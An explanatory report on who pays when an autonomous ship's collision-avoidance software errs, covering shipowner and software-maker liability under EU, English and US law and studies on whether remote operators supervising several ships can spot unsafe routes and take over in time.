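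The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code a month later, which removed that reason for waiting. At the same meeting, one State, which IMO's report does not name, wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The State also reiterated its right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

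A rule for "higher levels of autonomy" might not cover the six-ship example. An article published by Legal Wires proposes strict liability channelled to one party for fully autonomous ships, with the existing cap on payments. Ship A steered itself, but its owner could argue that it was not fully autonomous because a remote operator was assigned to supervise it, even though the operator was looking at ship B. Comité Maritime International uses a better test, which is whether the ship was authorised to operate without human supervision when the error happened. Even that test would exclude ship A if its approval required supervision that one person could not provide in practice.

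### Liability of the software maker

Product liability lets a victim claim compensation from the company that made a faulty product. In many countries it is strict, so the victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but normally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given how the maker presented it and how people can be expected to use it. Software that steers towards a visible ship in good weather seems to fail this test. The maker of ship A's software might reply that its manual required constant supervision and that the software was safe under it. That argument would be weak if the maker had advertised the system as suitable for one operator supervising six ships.

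Causation is likely to be harder to prove. The maker can blame the operator who did not override the software, the company that chose the alert settings or the officers on the crewed ship. A claimant could answer some of this by running ship A's recorded sensor data through a corrected version of the software. If the corrected version would have turned the ship in time, the collision probably would not have happened without the defect. But this test requires access to the data and the code, which the defendants usually hold.

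Some strict regimes also have a state-of-knowledge defence, under which the maker is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a maker cannot rely on its own failure to find the defect or on its competitors doing equally little testing. If an engineer could have found ship A's error by simulating thousands of head-on meetings, the defence should fail. It is more likely to succeed if a system trained on data reacts badly to a rare combination of waves, lights and radar echoes, and no available method would have revealed the defect.

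### The EU, England and the United States

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A maker cannot escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold if the defect came from a later update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

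All this would be very useful to the owner of the crewed ship, but the directive gives that owner no claim. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Both rules exclude a cargo ship owned by a company, as well as commercial cargo. An injured sailor could claim, and so could a family if ship A hit their private yacht. Software already on the market by 9 December remains under the 1985 directive, which did not expressly mention software.

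English law has a similar gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability on producers, but not for damage to business property, so the crewed ship's owner would have to prove that the software maker was negligent in designing or testing its product.

English judges have sometimes been reluctant to let claimants bypass the shipowner. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor from a classification society, which checks that ships meet technical standards, allowed a damaged ship to continue its voyage. The ship sank, and the House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, partly because such a duty would upset the established division of risk between cargo owners and shipowners. A software maker could cite the case, but its position would be weaker because the judges gave weight to the society's non-profit role in promoting safety at sea, whereas the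 maker would have sold the product that steered the ship into a collision.

American law is more favorable to a commercial victim. In *East River* (1986), the Supreme Court accepted strict product liability as part of maritime law. The Court did not let a commercial buyer use it to recover for damage that a product does only to itself, but the crewed ship is other property, so its owner could try a strict liability claim. However, American courts have not settled whether software on its own is always a "product".

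### Why a claim against the maker has no cap

The 1976 limitation convention does not normally protect software makers, since the shipowner is not responsible for them. CMI's 2025 report notes that nothing in the 1910 Convention prevents a claim against a manufacturer as well as the shipowner. Such claims are already possible after collisions between conventional ships but seem rare, perhaps because they are hard to win.

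A defendant with uncapped liability is attractive to the victim of a large collision, but the exposure is alarming for the maker because one error could cause collisions by many ships at once. The Comité Maritime International thinks that shifting liability from owners to makers would raise significant questions for the present insurance system.

The wording of a reform could affect who can rely on the cap. If lawmakers made shipowners responsible for the maker's negligence, the maker might also gain the right to limit its liability. The crewed ship's owner could then sue the autonomous ship's owner as well as the maker, but could no longer make either pay in full. Lawmakers should be able to avoid this by making the shipowner liable for a defect in the ship rather than for the acts of whoever wrote the code.

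### How an owner can recover from the maker

A shipowner who pays the victim may want to recover the money from the company whose software failed. Existing strict liability regimes allow this. The oil pollution convention, for example, preserves the owner's right of recourse against third parties.

An owner would naturally look first to its contract, but that contract is often with the shipyard, which bought the navigation system from a separate supplier. The yard's guarantee commonly lasts about a year and excludes losses such as liability to another ship. If the software fails in the third year, the owner may recover nothing under the contract.

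Without a useful contract, the owner can seek a contribution from the maker. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows someone who is liable for damage to recover part or all of the payment from anyone else liable for the same damage. Ship A's owner would have to prove that the maker was liable to the crewed ship's owner for negligence, even though the owner's own liability did not depend on fault.

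Recovery for ship A's own damage may depend on how the owner acquired the software. If the yard supplied it as part of the ship, an American court may treat the whole ship as the product that damaged itself and limit the owner to claims under its contract. If the owner bought the software later from a separate supplier, the court is more likely to treat the ship as other property, separate from the product.

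Makers also have bargaining power. A maker worried about unlimited liability can refuse to sell unless ship A's owner agrees to reimburse it for claims by third parties. The crewed ship's owner could then recover in full from the maker, and ship A's owner would have to reimburse the maker. This might even cost ship A's owner more than strict liability would, if the owner's liability cap did not apply to the reimbursement.

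### Who pays whom after the collision with ship A

In a hypothetical collision between a crewed ship and ship A, everyone on both ships was careful, but the software was defective. The crewed ship lost $10 million, ship A lost $6 million, and ship A's owner can cap its liability at $4.65 million.

| Rule | Crewed ship's owner receives | Crewed ship's owner bears | Ship A's owner bears before recourse |
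|---|---|---|---|
| Human fault only | Nothing | 10 million | 6 million |
| Strict liability of the shipowner | 4.65 million from ship A's owner | 5.35 million | 10.65 million |
| Liability of the software maker | 10 million from the maker | Nothing | 6 million |
| Both | 4.65 million from ship A's owner and 5.35 million from the maker | Nothing | 10.65 million |

Liability for a defective ship would give the same figures here as strict liability. With full recourse, the maker would end up bearing all 16 million. In practice, how much of that anyone could collect would depend on the maker's contracts, insurance and solvency.

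If the crewed ship's officers were a quarter to blame, the choice of rule matters even more to that ship's owner. On the strictest view of human fault, the crewed ship's owner owes ship A's owner 6 million. If the software's error counts as ship A's fault, the crewed ship's owner is instead owed a net 6 million, of which it can collect 4.65 million under the cap.

The combined rule is the best of the four for victims. The shipowner is easy to identify, usually has insurance and can pay early, while the maker is liable for losses above the cap. The crewed ship's owner would not have to prove that the remote operator was at fault. The maker would still have strong reason to prove it, because its best defence against both claims is that a competent operator would have noticed the bad turn and overridden it.

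## Can the operator tell that a route is unsafe?

That defence assumes that a competent operator could have recognised that the turn was unsafe. An operator who looks at ship A's screen sees only the route the software has calculated, usually as a line on a chart, and has to judge whether it is safe. Sometimes an alarm prompts them to look. But if the software has misread the traffic, it may detect no problem and sound no alarm, and the operator then has to find the error unprompted.

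### How the software selects a manoeuvre

An autonomous ship divides its work between navigation, guidance and control, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025). Navigation combines data from cameras, laser sensors, position signals and other sources into a picture of the ship and the traffic around it. Guidance uses that picture to choose a track, and control adjusts the rudder and engines to follow it.

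*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method for the guidance step. The software starts from the course and speed that the autopilot is following and generates candidate tracks, each with a different change of course or speed. It simulates where each track would take the ship and predicts where the other vessels will be. It then gives each track penalties for collision risk, for breaching the COLREG, for leaving the planned course or speed, and for departing from the software's previous choice. The ship follows the track with the lowest total penalty for five seconds, and then the software repeats the calculation, which it would do 48 times in the four minutes before ship A's collision.

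Some invented figures show how this works when ship A meets the crewed ship head-on:

| Candidate track | Collision risk | COLREG breach | Leaving the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 90 | 20 | 0 | 110 |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Turn 15° to port | 10 | 30 | 8 | 48 |

The software correctly turns to starboard. Now suppose that a radar error places the crewed ship half a mile to one side of its true position. Every later step works as designed. The software gives keeping course a collision penalty of only 5 and no COLREG penalty, so the total for that option falls to 5 and ship A keeps its course.

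The operator's chance of noticing depends on where the error arose. If the designers set the penalty for leaving the plan too high, the route will pass too close to a ship shown on the chart, and an attentive operator can see that. If the software wrongly predicted that the other ship would turn, the operator can see the mistake only when that ship fails to turn. The radar error is the hardest to catch because the chart shows a safe distance between the two ships. To notice it, the operator would have to compare the chart with a camera image or another independent source.

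### What reaches the operator's screen

Jose and colleagues built a display for this kind of software. A map shows the proposed track, the original route, one alternative and the predicted movements of other vessels. Beside the map, the display lists the courses and speeds for each option, details of detected vessels, and a short reason for preferring the proposed track to each of the others. To produce the reason, the software finds the penalty on which the proposed track has the biggest advantage and converts it into something a navigator can use, such as the closest distance between two ships or the number of a COLREG rule.

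This keeps the explanation short but makes it one-sided, because the method considers only the points on which the proposed track is better. An operator looking for danger needs to know the track's worst feature. The explanation also relies on the same picture of the traffic as the track, so if the sensors missed a fishing boat, the explanation will not mention it either.

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) sketches a screen for an operator responding to a ship's alarm. It shows the type of encounter, the weather and visibility, the software's analysis and intended action, and alternatives the operator can select with a click. A shrinking pie chart shows how long remains before the ship acts on its own. Porathe concedes that the screen depends on the automation having interpreted the situation correctly, which will not always be possible.

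The screen also appears only after an alarm. The operator in the six-ship example can monitor five ships only passively while working on the sixth, so is unlikely to find an error that raises no alarm.

### When competent navigators disagree

Even when the operator has a correct picture of the traffic, the right action may be a matter of judgement. Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers videos of four encounters on a ferry route and asked them to accept or decline the software's manoeuvre in each. All four accepted it in both encounters with a single vessel. In another video, the ship met two vessels head-on. One officer accepted the manoeuvre, but the other three declined it because they wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule.

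The turn to starboard that Rule 14 requires may suit one oncoming ship but leave too little room for another, and the rule does not cover that case. Agreeing on a different manoeuvre by radio may be better seamanship, though it is dangerous if one ship misunderstands. The study cannot show who was right, because it had only four participants and the other vessels held their courses by design. But expert witnesses in a collision case could disagree in the same way, and it would then be hard to argue that any competent operator would have rejected the route.

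An operator may also find it hard to tell when a safe route has become unsafe. Suppose a ship approaches ship A from port and has to give way. Under Rule 17 of the COLREG, ship A should at first keep its course and speed. It may act once the other ship is clearly failing to give way, and it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself. Porathe's sample screen for this situation recommends keeping course and speed. This advice is correct at four miles and could be disastrous at half a mile, but the rule doesn't specify the distance at which it stops being correct. An operator who agreed with the software early on would have to keep checking whether its advice was still safe.

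### Experiments on showing the software's reasoning

Koen van de Merwe has studied whether operators do better when they can see why the software chose a manoeuvre, a property researchers call transparency. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information a supervisor needs, then developed displays in workshops with five.

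For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More transparency improved the navigators' situational awareness without adding to their mental workload. It also offset the effect of complex traffic on that awareness. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's plan when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advised caution in using such displays when time is short.

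This is good evidence that explanations help navigators understand a plan, but weaker evidence that they help navigators reject a bad one, because the task was to interpret the system's information. An operator could understand why ship A was keeping its course and still not know that the radar showed the crewed ship in the wrong position.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested several layers of information on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. The participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situational awareness, and participants showed a tendency toward passive decision-making. If a display presents a plan clearly and confidently, an operator may watch the plan unfold instead of questioning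 it.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports experiments in which an aid sometimes gave bad steering advice by design. Psychology students steered a ship in a simplified online task. The aid recommended a turn or no change, and the students had eight seconds to decide what to do. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the aid recommended the wrong turn in four of the 32 encounters that required a turn. The students barely distinguished between correct and wrong turn advice, following the correct advice 72% of the time and the wrong advice 68% of the time.

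The researchers had told these students beforehand which factors the aid considered, including the collision regulations. In an earlier version of the task, the aid ignored the regulations and participants followed its wrong advice 85% of the time. The explanation may have made the students more discerning, but the change to the aid could also account for some of the improvement.

The second experiment, with 56 students, tested whether displaying the aid's confidence in each recommendation helped. Students who saw the confidence score followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The scores ranged only from 65% to 80%, so they may have been too similar to be useful.

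Most of the wider evidence on transparency comes from other fields. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found six experiments in which people responded to an automated system's proposals. In most of them, participants chose or checked plans for unmanned vehicles, and in another they acted as air traffic controllers. The mental task is similar to checking a route, but participants did not have to interpret the COLREG or guess what the officer on another ship would do.

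### Long watches, false alarms and lost practice

An operator may also miss an unsafe route because nothing has gone wrong for hours. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 gamers and navigators passively monitor simulated vessels for either five or 30 minutes. The participants then handled one critical event that the automation reported and another that they had to detect themselves. Monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly reassuring, but an eight-hour shift ashore is 16 times as long as the longer session.

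Frequent false alarms can be as harmful as no alarm, because a remote operator who has dismissed many harmless collision warnings may well dismiss the next one, even if it is real. Porathe recounts how the engine control room of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* received 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine one morning in March 2019. The crew acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the generators shut down automatically and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people aboard. It came within a ship's length of running aground. Porathe, who wrote before the final accident report, presumes that the crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown.

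Automation also takes away the practice that operators need to judge a manoeuvre. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with five navigators on two Norwegian ferries that could cross automatically. One navigator described the crew as "the backup if something happens". On one ferry, where automation handled 50–70% of crossings, the crew steered by hand at least twice per shift so they wouldn't forget how. On the other, nearly every crossing was automatic, and one navigator had not steered manually for a year and a half.

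The navigators reported this themselves, and the study did not test their skills. The ferries' software also could not avoid collisions, so the crews still had to watch for traffic and take over when a small boat came too close. Operators of ships that avoid collisions by themselves would lose that practice too. Steering by hand twice a shift would do little to restore it, so they would need regular simulator sessions in which they decide for themselves when and how to give way.

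*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) found that people in the industry were generally open to AI advice but concerned about over-reliance, distraction and loss of expertise.

### When a click counts as a review

Under the MASS Code, a master is expected to approve a new voyage plan, but the click recording that approval does not prove that the master checked the plan. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), who studied people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions, note that operators may deliberately check automated advice less to manage their workload. This may be sensible for a master with six ships, because checking a plan that is probably right takes time away from a ship in trouble.

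The figures from Pharmer and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an approval is worth:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice that was correct | 87.5% | 75% |
| How often students followed correct advice | 72% | 75% |
| How often students followed wrong advice | 68% | 57% |
| Share of followed advice that was correct | 88% | 80% |

The last row is calculated from the other three. In the first experiment, students followed correct advice in 63% of all turn encounters (0.875 × 0.72) and wrong advice in 8.5% (0.125 × 0.68), so 88% of the advice they followed was correct (63 / 71.5). Their agreement raised the probability that the advice was correct by less than one percentage point, from 87.5%. Experienced masters with more than eight seconds should do much better, but a company that relies on their approval as a safeguard ought to measure how much better.

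To check a plan, a master needs to see the old and new routes on the same chart, with the changes marked. The display should list the closest distance to every ship and charted hazard, and the drawbacks of the new route. The master also needs a camera image or unprocessed radar picture to check whether the software has missed or misplaced anything. The four officers in the study by Jose and colleagues could pause and rewind the videos, but their answers still showed some uncertainty about whether the explanations gave them enough information to decide. Jose and colleagues suggested that the lack of a live camera feed and standard plotting tools may have been one reason.

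If a proper check takes three minutes and each ship requests four approvals an hour, six ships would require 72 minutes of checking every hour, so the master would have to skip or rush some checks. The company could reduce the number of requests by having the master approve limits in advance, such as a minimum passing distance and a maximum departure from the route. The software would then need approval only when it could not stay within those limits. This would also suit software that recalculates its track every five seconds, since nobody could approve each new track.

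After a collision, the log could help to show whether the master reviewed the plan. If they approved a plan with 40 waypoints two seconds after it arrived, they did not review it. A five-minute gap is less conclusive, because the master may have spent it on another ship. Better evidence would be whether the master opened the camera view and how often they had rejected plans before. A company can also include deliberately unsafe plans in simulator training without warning its masters. If they approve most of these plans, the company can hardly claim that their approval is a meaningful safeguard at sea.

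### The case for relying on the software

Overriding software can be dangerous too. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, ships passed almost twice as far apart on average when students followed correct turn advice as when they rejected it (61 pixels on the screen, compared with 32). If the students had been more sceptical, they would have caught more of the aid's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. Software can also work when people can't see. One of the ferry navigators called the automatic docking system "ingenious" in fog because it could dock in zero visibility.

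Conventional collision avoidance software has a different weakness. It works with positions and speeds and cannot interpret a scene. It may treat a boat flying a diving flag as another small obstacle, although the flag warns of people in the water. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to recognise such hazards. A fast monitor detects an unusual scene, and a slower model then selects a cautious short manoeuvre from a set that the system has already checked for clear water, or holds the ship in place. The operator can override the system at any time with a joystick.

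In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. The system's choices matched human judgements better than simple rules such as keeping course or stopping, and it kept the vessel further away from fires. In a trial on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator's takeover.

This is a promising way to catch errors that raise no alarm, because the monitor can call the operator to a ship whose ordinary navigation software has detected nothing wrong. But the study doesn't yet show that software notices hazards earlier than people do, because the researchers compared the system's choices with people's judgements of the same images, not with how quickly a look-out would have reacted. The simple rules were also only a stand-in for a full collision avoidance system. A monitor that uses the same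 camera as the navigation software could fail at the same time, for example when salt covers the lens.

Better software and displays would still change what a court could expect of the operator. If ship A's chart had shown the crewed ship in the wrong place, the maker could hardly argue that a competent operator would have noticed the danger from the chart alone. If the chart had correctly shown ship A's new track heading straight for the crewed ship, the operator could have seen the danger at a glance, without an explanation of the software's reasoning, but was looking at ship B.

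## Is there time to take over when one person watches several ships?

An operator who has been watching ship B can prevent a collision by ship A only if they can take over before ship A must turn. An operator watching several ships may also have to finish another task first.

### Takeover times on a single ship

A takeover on a highly automated inland vessel can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, according to Christensen and colleagues' summary of a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues.

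Estimates for ocean-going ships are much longer. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) uses a watch officer's call for the master to come to the bridge as a stand-in for a takeover, because from the master's point of view the ship has been running itself until the phone rings. The researchers sent an online questionnaire to shipping companies and seafarers' associations, and 47 qualified masters completed it. Thirty-eight of them had answered emergency calls, on average about 11 times in their careers.

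The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimate was ten minutes. For routine calls, the average was 6.1 minutes. More experienced masters did not give shorter estimates.

The masters also described their most stressful call. On average, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available. Collision avoidance was the most common reason for these calls, although masters deal with it throughout their careers. The researchers suspect that officers had called them too late.

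An operator at a console doesn't have to climb the stairs to the bridge, so these figures may overstate how long a takeover takes in an ROC. But a master arriving on the bridge can get an explanation from the officer there, while the operator of a crewless ship has only alarms and screens. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. The survey also relied on memory and covered only 47 masters, so the three-minute average is a rough guide at best.

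Porathe says that whether a remote operator needs six seconds or six minutes to take over depends on how complex the situation is and how long the operator's attention has been elsewhere. A watch officer who has followed an encounter from the start may be able to act within seconds. Someone who has been busy with another vessel is more likely to need minutes.

### From miles to minutes

The time available for a takeover depends on the distance between the ships when the alert sounds, the distance at which the turn must begin, and the speed at which the ships are closing:

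available time = (alert distance − turning distance) ÷ closing speed

Ship A and the crewed ship are each travelling at 15 knots, so they are closing at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. Suppose ship A has to begin its turn when they are one mile apart. If it turns 30 degrees then and the other ship holds its course, they will pass about a quarter of a mile apart, ignoring the time ship A takes to respond to its rudder. If ship A made the same turn at half a mile, the clearance would be only half as much.

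An alert at two miles, four minutes before impact, therefore leaves two minutes for the takeover, and an alert at six miles leaves ten.

| Alert distance | Time until ship A must turn | Left after a 20-second takeover | Left after a 2.9-minute takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 2 min | 1 min 40 s | 54 s too late |
| 4 miles | 6 min | 5 min 40 s | 3 min 6 s |
| 6 miles | 10 min | 9 min 40 s | 7 min 6 s |

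An operator who needed as long as the average master would begin the turn when the ships were just over half a mile apart. One who needed 20 seconds would have plenty of time. There is too little evidence to say which figure is closer for a trained person at a good workstation, but an alert at two miles leaves enough time only if the operator needs well under two minutes to take over.

The alert might take five seconds to reach the screen. The operator might then need 15 seconds to select ship A, 60 to understand the traffic, 20 to choose a manoeuvre and five to send the command, which leaves 15 seconds of the two minutes. If the operator also needs a minute to leave ship B in a safe condition, the turn begins 45 seconds late.

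The ordinary delay in the connection hardly matters here. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the ships get about 15 metres closer each second, so they get only 30 metres closer during a two-second delay. An outage is more serious, because they get half a nautical mile closer every minute it lasts.

### Experiments with more than one ship

In the simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues, 32 gamers and navigators supervised either one or three vessels. They had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and only some had a decision support system. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without the support system. Neither group did better than the other, so navigational training alone did not solve the problem.

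These conditions could easily occur together at an ROC, because an operator with three ships is more likely to start late on any one of them and so have less time left. But even the longer window was only half of the two minutes available for ship A, so the experiment can't show whether supervising three vessels would still be a handicap with ten minutes available.

*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) also found higher workload with three ships than with one. Some of the display designs tested were particularly hard for novices.

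*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis, tested 13 people with maritime experience in a simulated control centre at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Four watched one vessel, four watched three and five watched six. Each person did four half-hour sessions, three of which contained an incident: a breach of the COLREGs, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failure. The centre deliberately had no audible alarms.

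| Vessels watched | Average workload rating | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

Participants who watched six ships reported a significantly higher workload and poorer situational awareness than those who watched one. Nearly all of the increase in workload came between one ship and three. Perhaps people who cannot follow every ship stop trying, so further ships add little to the effort they feel.

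Reaction times did not differ significantly between participants supervising one, three and six ships. With four or five people in each group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, so this result is not evidence that supervising six ships is as safe as supervising one. In one of the incidents, the average closest distance to the other vessel was about 200 metres for participants with one ship, 55 metres for those with three and under 40 metres for those with six. Starting distances varied, and the differences in passing distance across all the incidents were not significant either, but the pattern is worth testing with more people.

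*Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023) examines where operators direct their attention. Eight experienced navigators, four of whom worked for the Norwegian vessel traffic service, watched a 12-minute recording of three cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord. Because it was a recording, they could only describe what they would have done. When one ship came onto a collision course with a leisure craft, five of the six participants with usable data kept looking at a small area around those two vessels.

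That was the right place to look, but it left the other two ships largely unwatched. About a minute after this encounter in the recording, another of the ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots. The researchers want further work on tunnel vision when one person controls several ships.

In *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, Kari, Gausdal and Steinert (2022) measured the brain activity of three people who supervised three ships and then five. Stress and workload rose with five ships, but that scenario also took place at night, in strong wind, with more traffic and a harder route. Any of those changes could explain the increase, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of supervising more ships.

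Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. The idea of six ships per operator comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that ended in 2015. Porathe, who took part in the project, says the figure of six was for open ocean with very few ships around. Its researchers expected operators to supervise fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one during mooring.

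According to Arholm, MUNIN proposed that operators spend five minutes actively monitoring each ship and then 30 minutes passively monitoring all of them. Its report did not explain how anyone had tested the routine or the number of ships per operator, and marked the results as inconclusive. Taken literally, the routine leaves 55 minutes between active checks of the same ship when an operator has six ships. At 15 knots, a ship would travel nearly 14 nautical miles in that time.

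### Estimates borrowed from drones and cars

Researchers who study drones and ground robots estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a figure they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a ship runs for 120 minutes between alerts and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of ships one operator can handle, is 120 ÷ 10 + 1 = 13.

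This estimate comes from work on other vehicles, and it overstates how much an operator supervising ships can handle. It assumes that vehicles need help one at a time or can wait until the operator is free. A small drone can often hover while it waits, but a ship on a collision course has no equivalent way to wait.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when several self-driving cars request remote help at once. In the study, 23 people with no experience of remote control guided simulated cars through road works. They received between one and four requests at once and had two minutes to deal with them all. With more requests, they missed more of them and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. The software could present seven requests at once, but the researchers stopped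 at four because pilot tests showed that this was already highly demanding.

The method of control made a big difference. Participants did best when they selected one of several paths the car proposed, and worst when they had to draw the path with a mouse. The gap was widest with four requests. An ROC could likewise offer the operator a few manoeuvres to choose from, but the operator would then depend on the software to include a safe one.

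The comparison with ships is limited because the cars kept their own collision avoidance throughout, and a neglected car stopped and held up the traffic behind it. On ship A, the collision avoidance itself has gone wrong.

### How often an alert finds the operator busy

The more ships an operator supervises, the more likely they are to be busy with one when another raises an alert. Suppose an operator supervises six ships, each ship raises an alert every two hours on average, at random times, and each alert takes the operator ten minutes to handle. When ship A raises an alert, the operator may be dealing with one of the other five. While the operator is free, those five together raise an alert every 24 minutes on average, so the operator alternates between free spells of about 24 minutes and busy spells of ten. They are therefore busy for 10 ÷ 34 of the time, or 29%.

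The general formula is:

p = (N − 1)a ÷ (1 + (N − 1)a)

Here p is the chance that the operator is busy when a new alert arrives, N is the number of ships, and a is each ship's alert rate multiplied by the handling time. In this example, a is 10 ÷ 120, or about 0.083.

| Ships per operator | Average free spell between alerts from the other ships | Chance that an alert finds the operator busy |
|---|---|---|
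| 2 | 120 min | 8% |
| 3 | 60 min | 14% |
| 6 | 24 min | 29% |
| 13 | 10 min | 50% |

The last row is the fan-out number, the point at which an operator is fully used by the fan-out formula. At that point, 50% of alerts arrive when no operator is free, whatever the alert rate and handling time.

Doubling the fleet from three ships to six roughly doubles the chance that the operator is already busy when an alert arrives, and it also roughly doubles the number of alerts. In an eight-hour shift, an alert would arrive while the operator was busy once or twice with three ships, and between six and seven times with six.

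The inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If each ship raised an alert only once every eight hours and the operator needed five minutes to handle it, the chance with six ships would fall to 5%.

The formula assumes that if an alert comes in while the operator is busy, it passes to somebody else or goes unanswered. But an operator whose first job can wait could switch to a more urgent ship, so in those cases the figures overstate the danger.

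When alerts cluster, the formula understates the chance that the operator is already busy, because it treats the ships as independent of one another. Fog can degrade the cameras on every ship in the same waters, and a network fault can cut off several ships at once. If fog made each of six ships raise an alert every 20 minutes instead of every two hours, the chance of finding the operator busy would rise from 29% to 71%. Each alert would probably also take longer to handle. An average over a calm month can therefore be low even if the month includes a few hours when one person cannot cope.

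### Earlier alerts

Moving the alert from two miles to six gives the operator eight more minutes to understand ship A's situation or finish work on another ship. Suppose every job takes exactly ten minutes and a takeover takes three. An operator who receives the alert at six miles can spend up to seven more minutes on ship B and still turn ship A in time. Since the alert is equally likely to arrive at any point in the job, the operator could respond in time to about 70% of the alerts that arrive during another job, if no third ship needed help. With six ships, the share of alerts not answered in time would fall from 29% to about 9%.

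But earlier alerts would also be more frequent, because many ships that seem to be on a collision course at six miles will turn long before there is any danger. If each ship then alerted the operator every 40 minutes instead of every two hours, and each alert still took ten minutes to handle, the chance of finding the operator busy would rise to 56% and alerts would start to queue. If an early alert needed only a two-minute look, the chance would be 20%.

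This is a good argument for giving warnings in stages, as *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (2024) proposes for ships on rivers and canals. A quiet first notice could prompt the operator to look briefly, and a loud alarm could follow only if the other ship failed to turn. The operator would then already know something about the encounter when the alarm sounded.

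The software could also account for how busy the operator is. Porathe recommends "operator readiness levels", which give the automation an estimate of how long the operator is likely to take to respond. In the six-ship example, the operator's work on ship B would lower their readiness for ship A, so ship A could alert them sooner, slow down or keep further away from other traffic. The company could use these levels to plan shifts so that one operator does not have several ships in busy waters at the same time.

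None of this helps if the danger arises late. Ship A's software put it on a collision course by changing its route. If it did so two miles from the crewed ship, there was nothing to warn about at six miles. The alert would have to come before the change. For example, a rule could bar the software from turning towards another ship within a certain distance unless a person confirms the turn or immediate danger requires it. If the software does not recognise the danger at all, it will not give an alert at any distance.

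### Spare operators

*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency, examines almost exactly this arrangement. One bridge operator and one engine operator supervise three identical crewless ships from shore. Industry experts spent two days listing what could go wrong, and the researchers then used a fault tree to trace how those hazards could lead to a collision. The results are expert judgements rather than measurements.

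One of the main risks was that an operator would miss an alarm because they were doing something more important or because other alarms drowned it out. Another was that the operator would notice the alarm but be unable to respond in time. The study recommended keeping an off-duty operator on call and training the engine operator to supervise navigation when the bridge operator is absent or occupied. It also called for strict rules on how many ships an ROC may operate manually at once.

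Someone on call at home can replace a colleague who falls ill or help through a foggy night, but cannot help with an alert that leaves two minutes to respond. Such an alert requires a second person who is already in the room and, in the six-ship example, is not also dealing with ship B's engine trouble.

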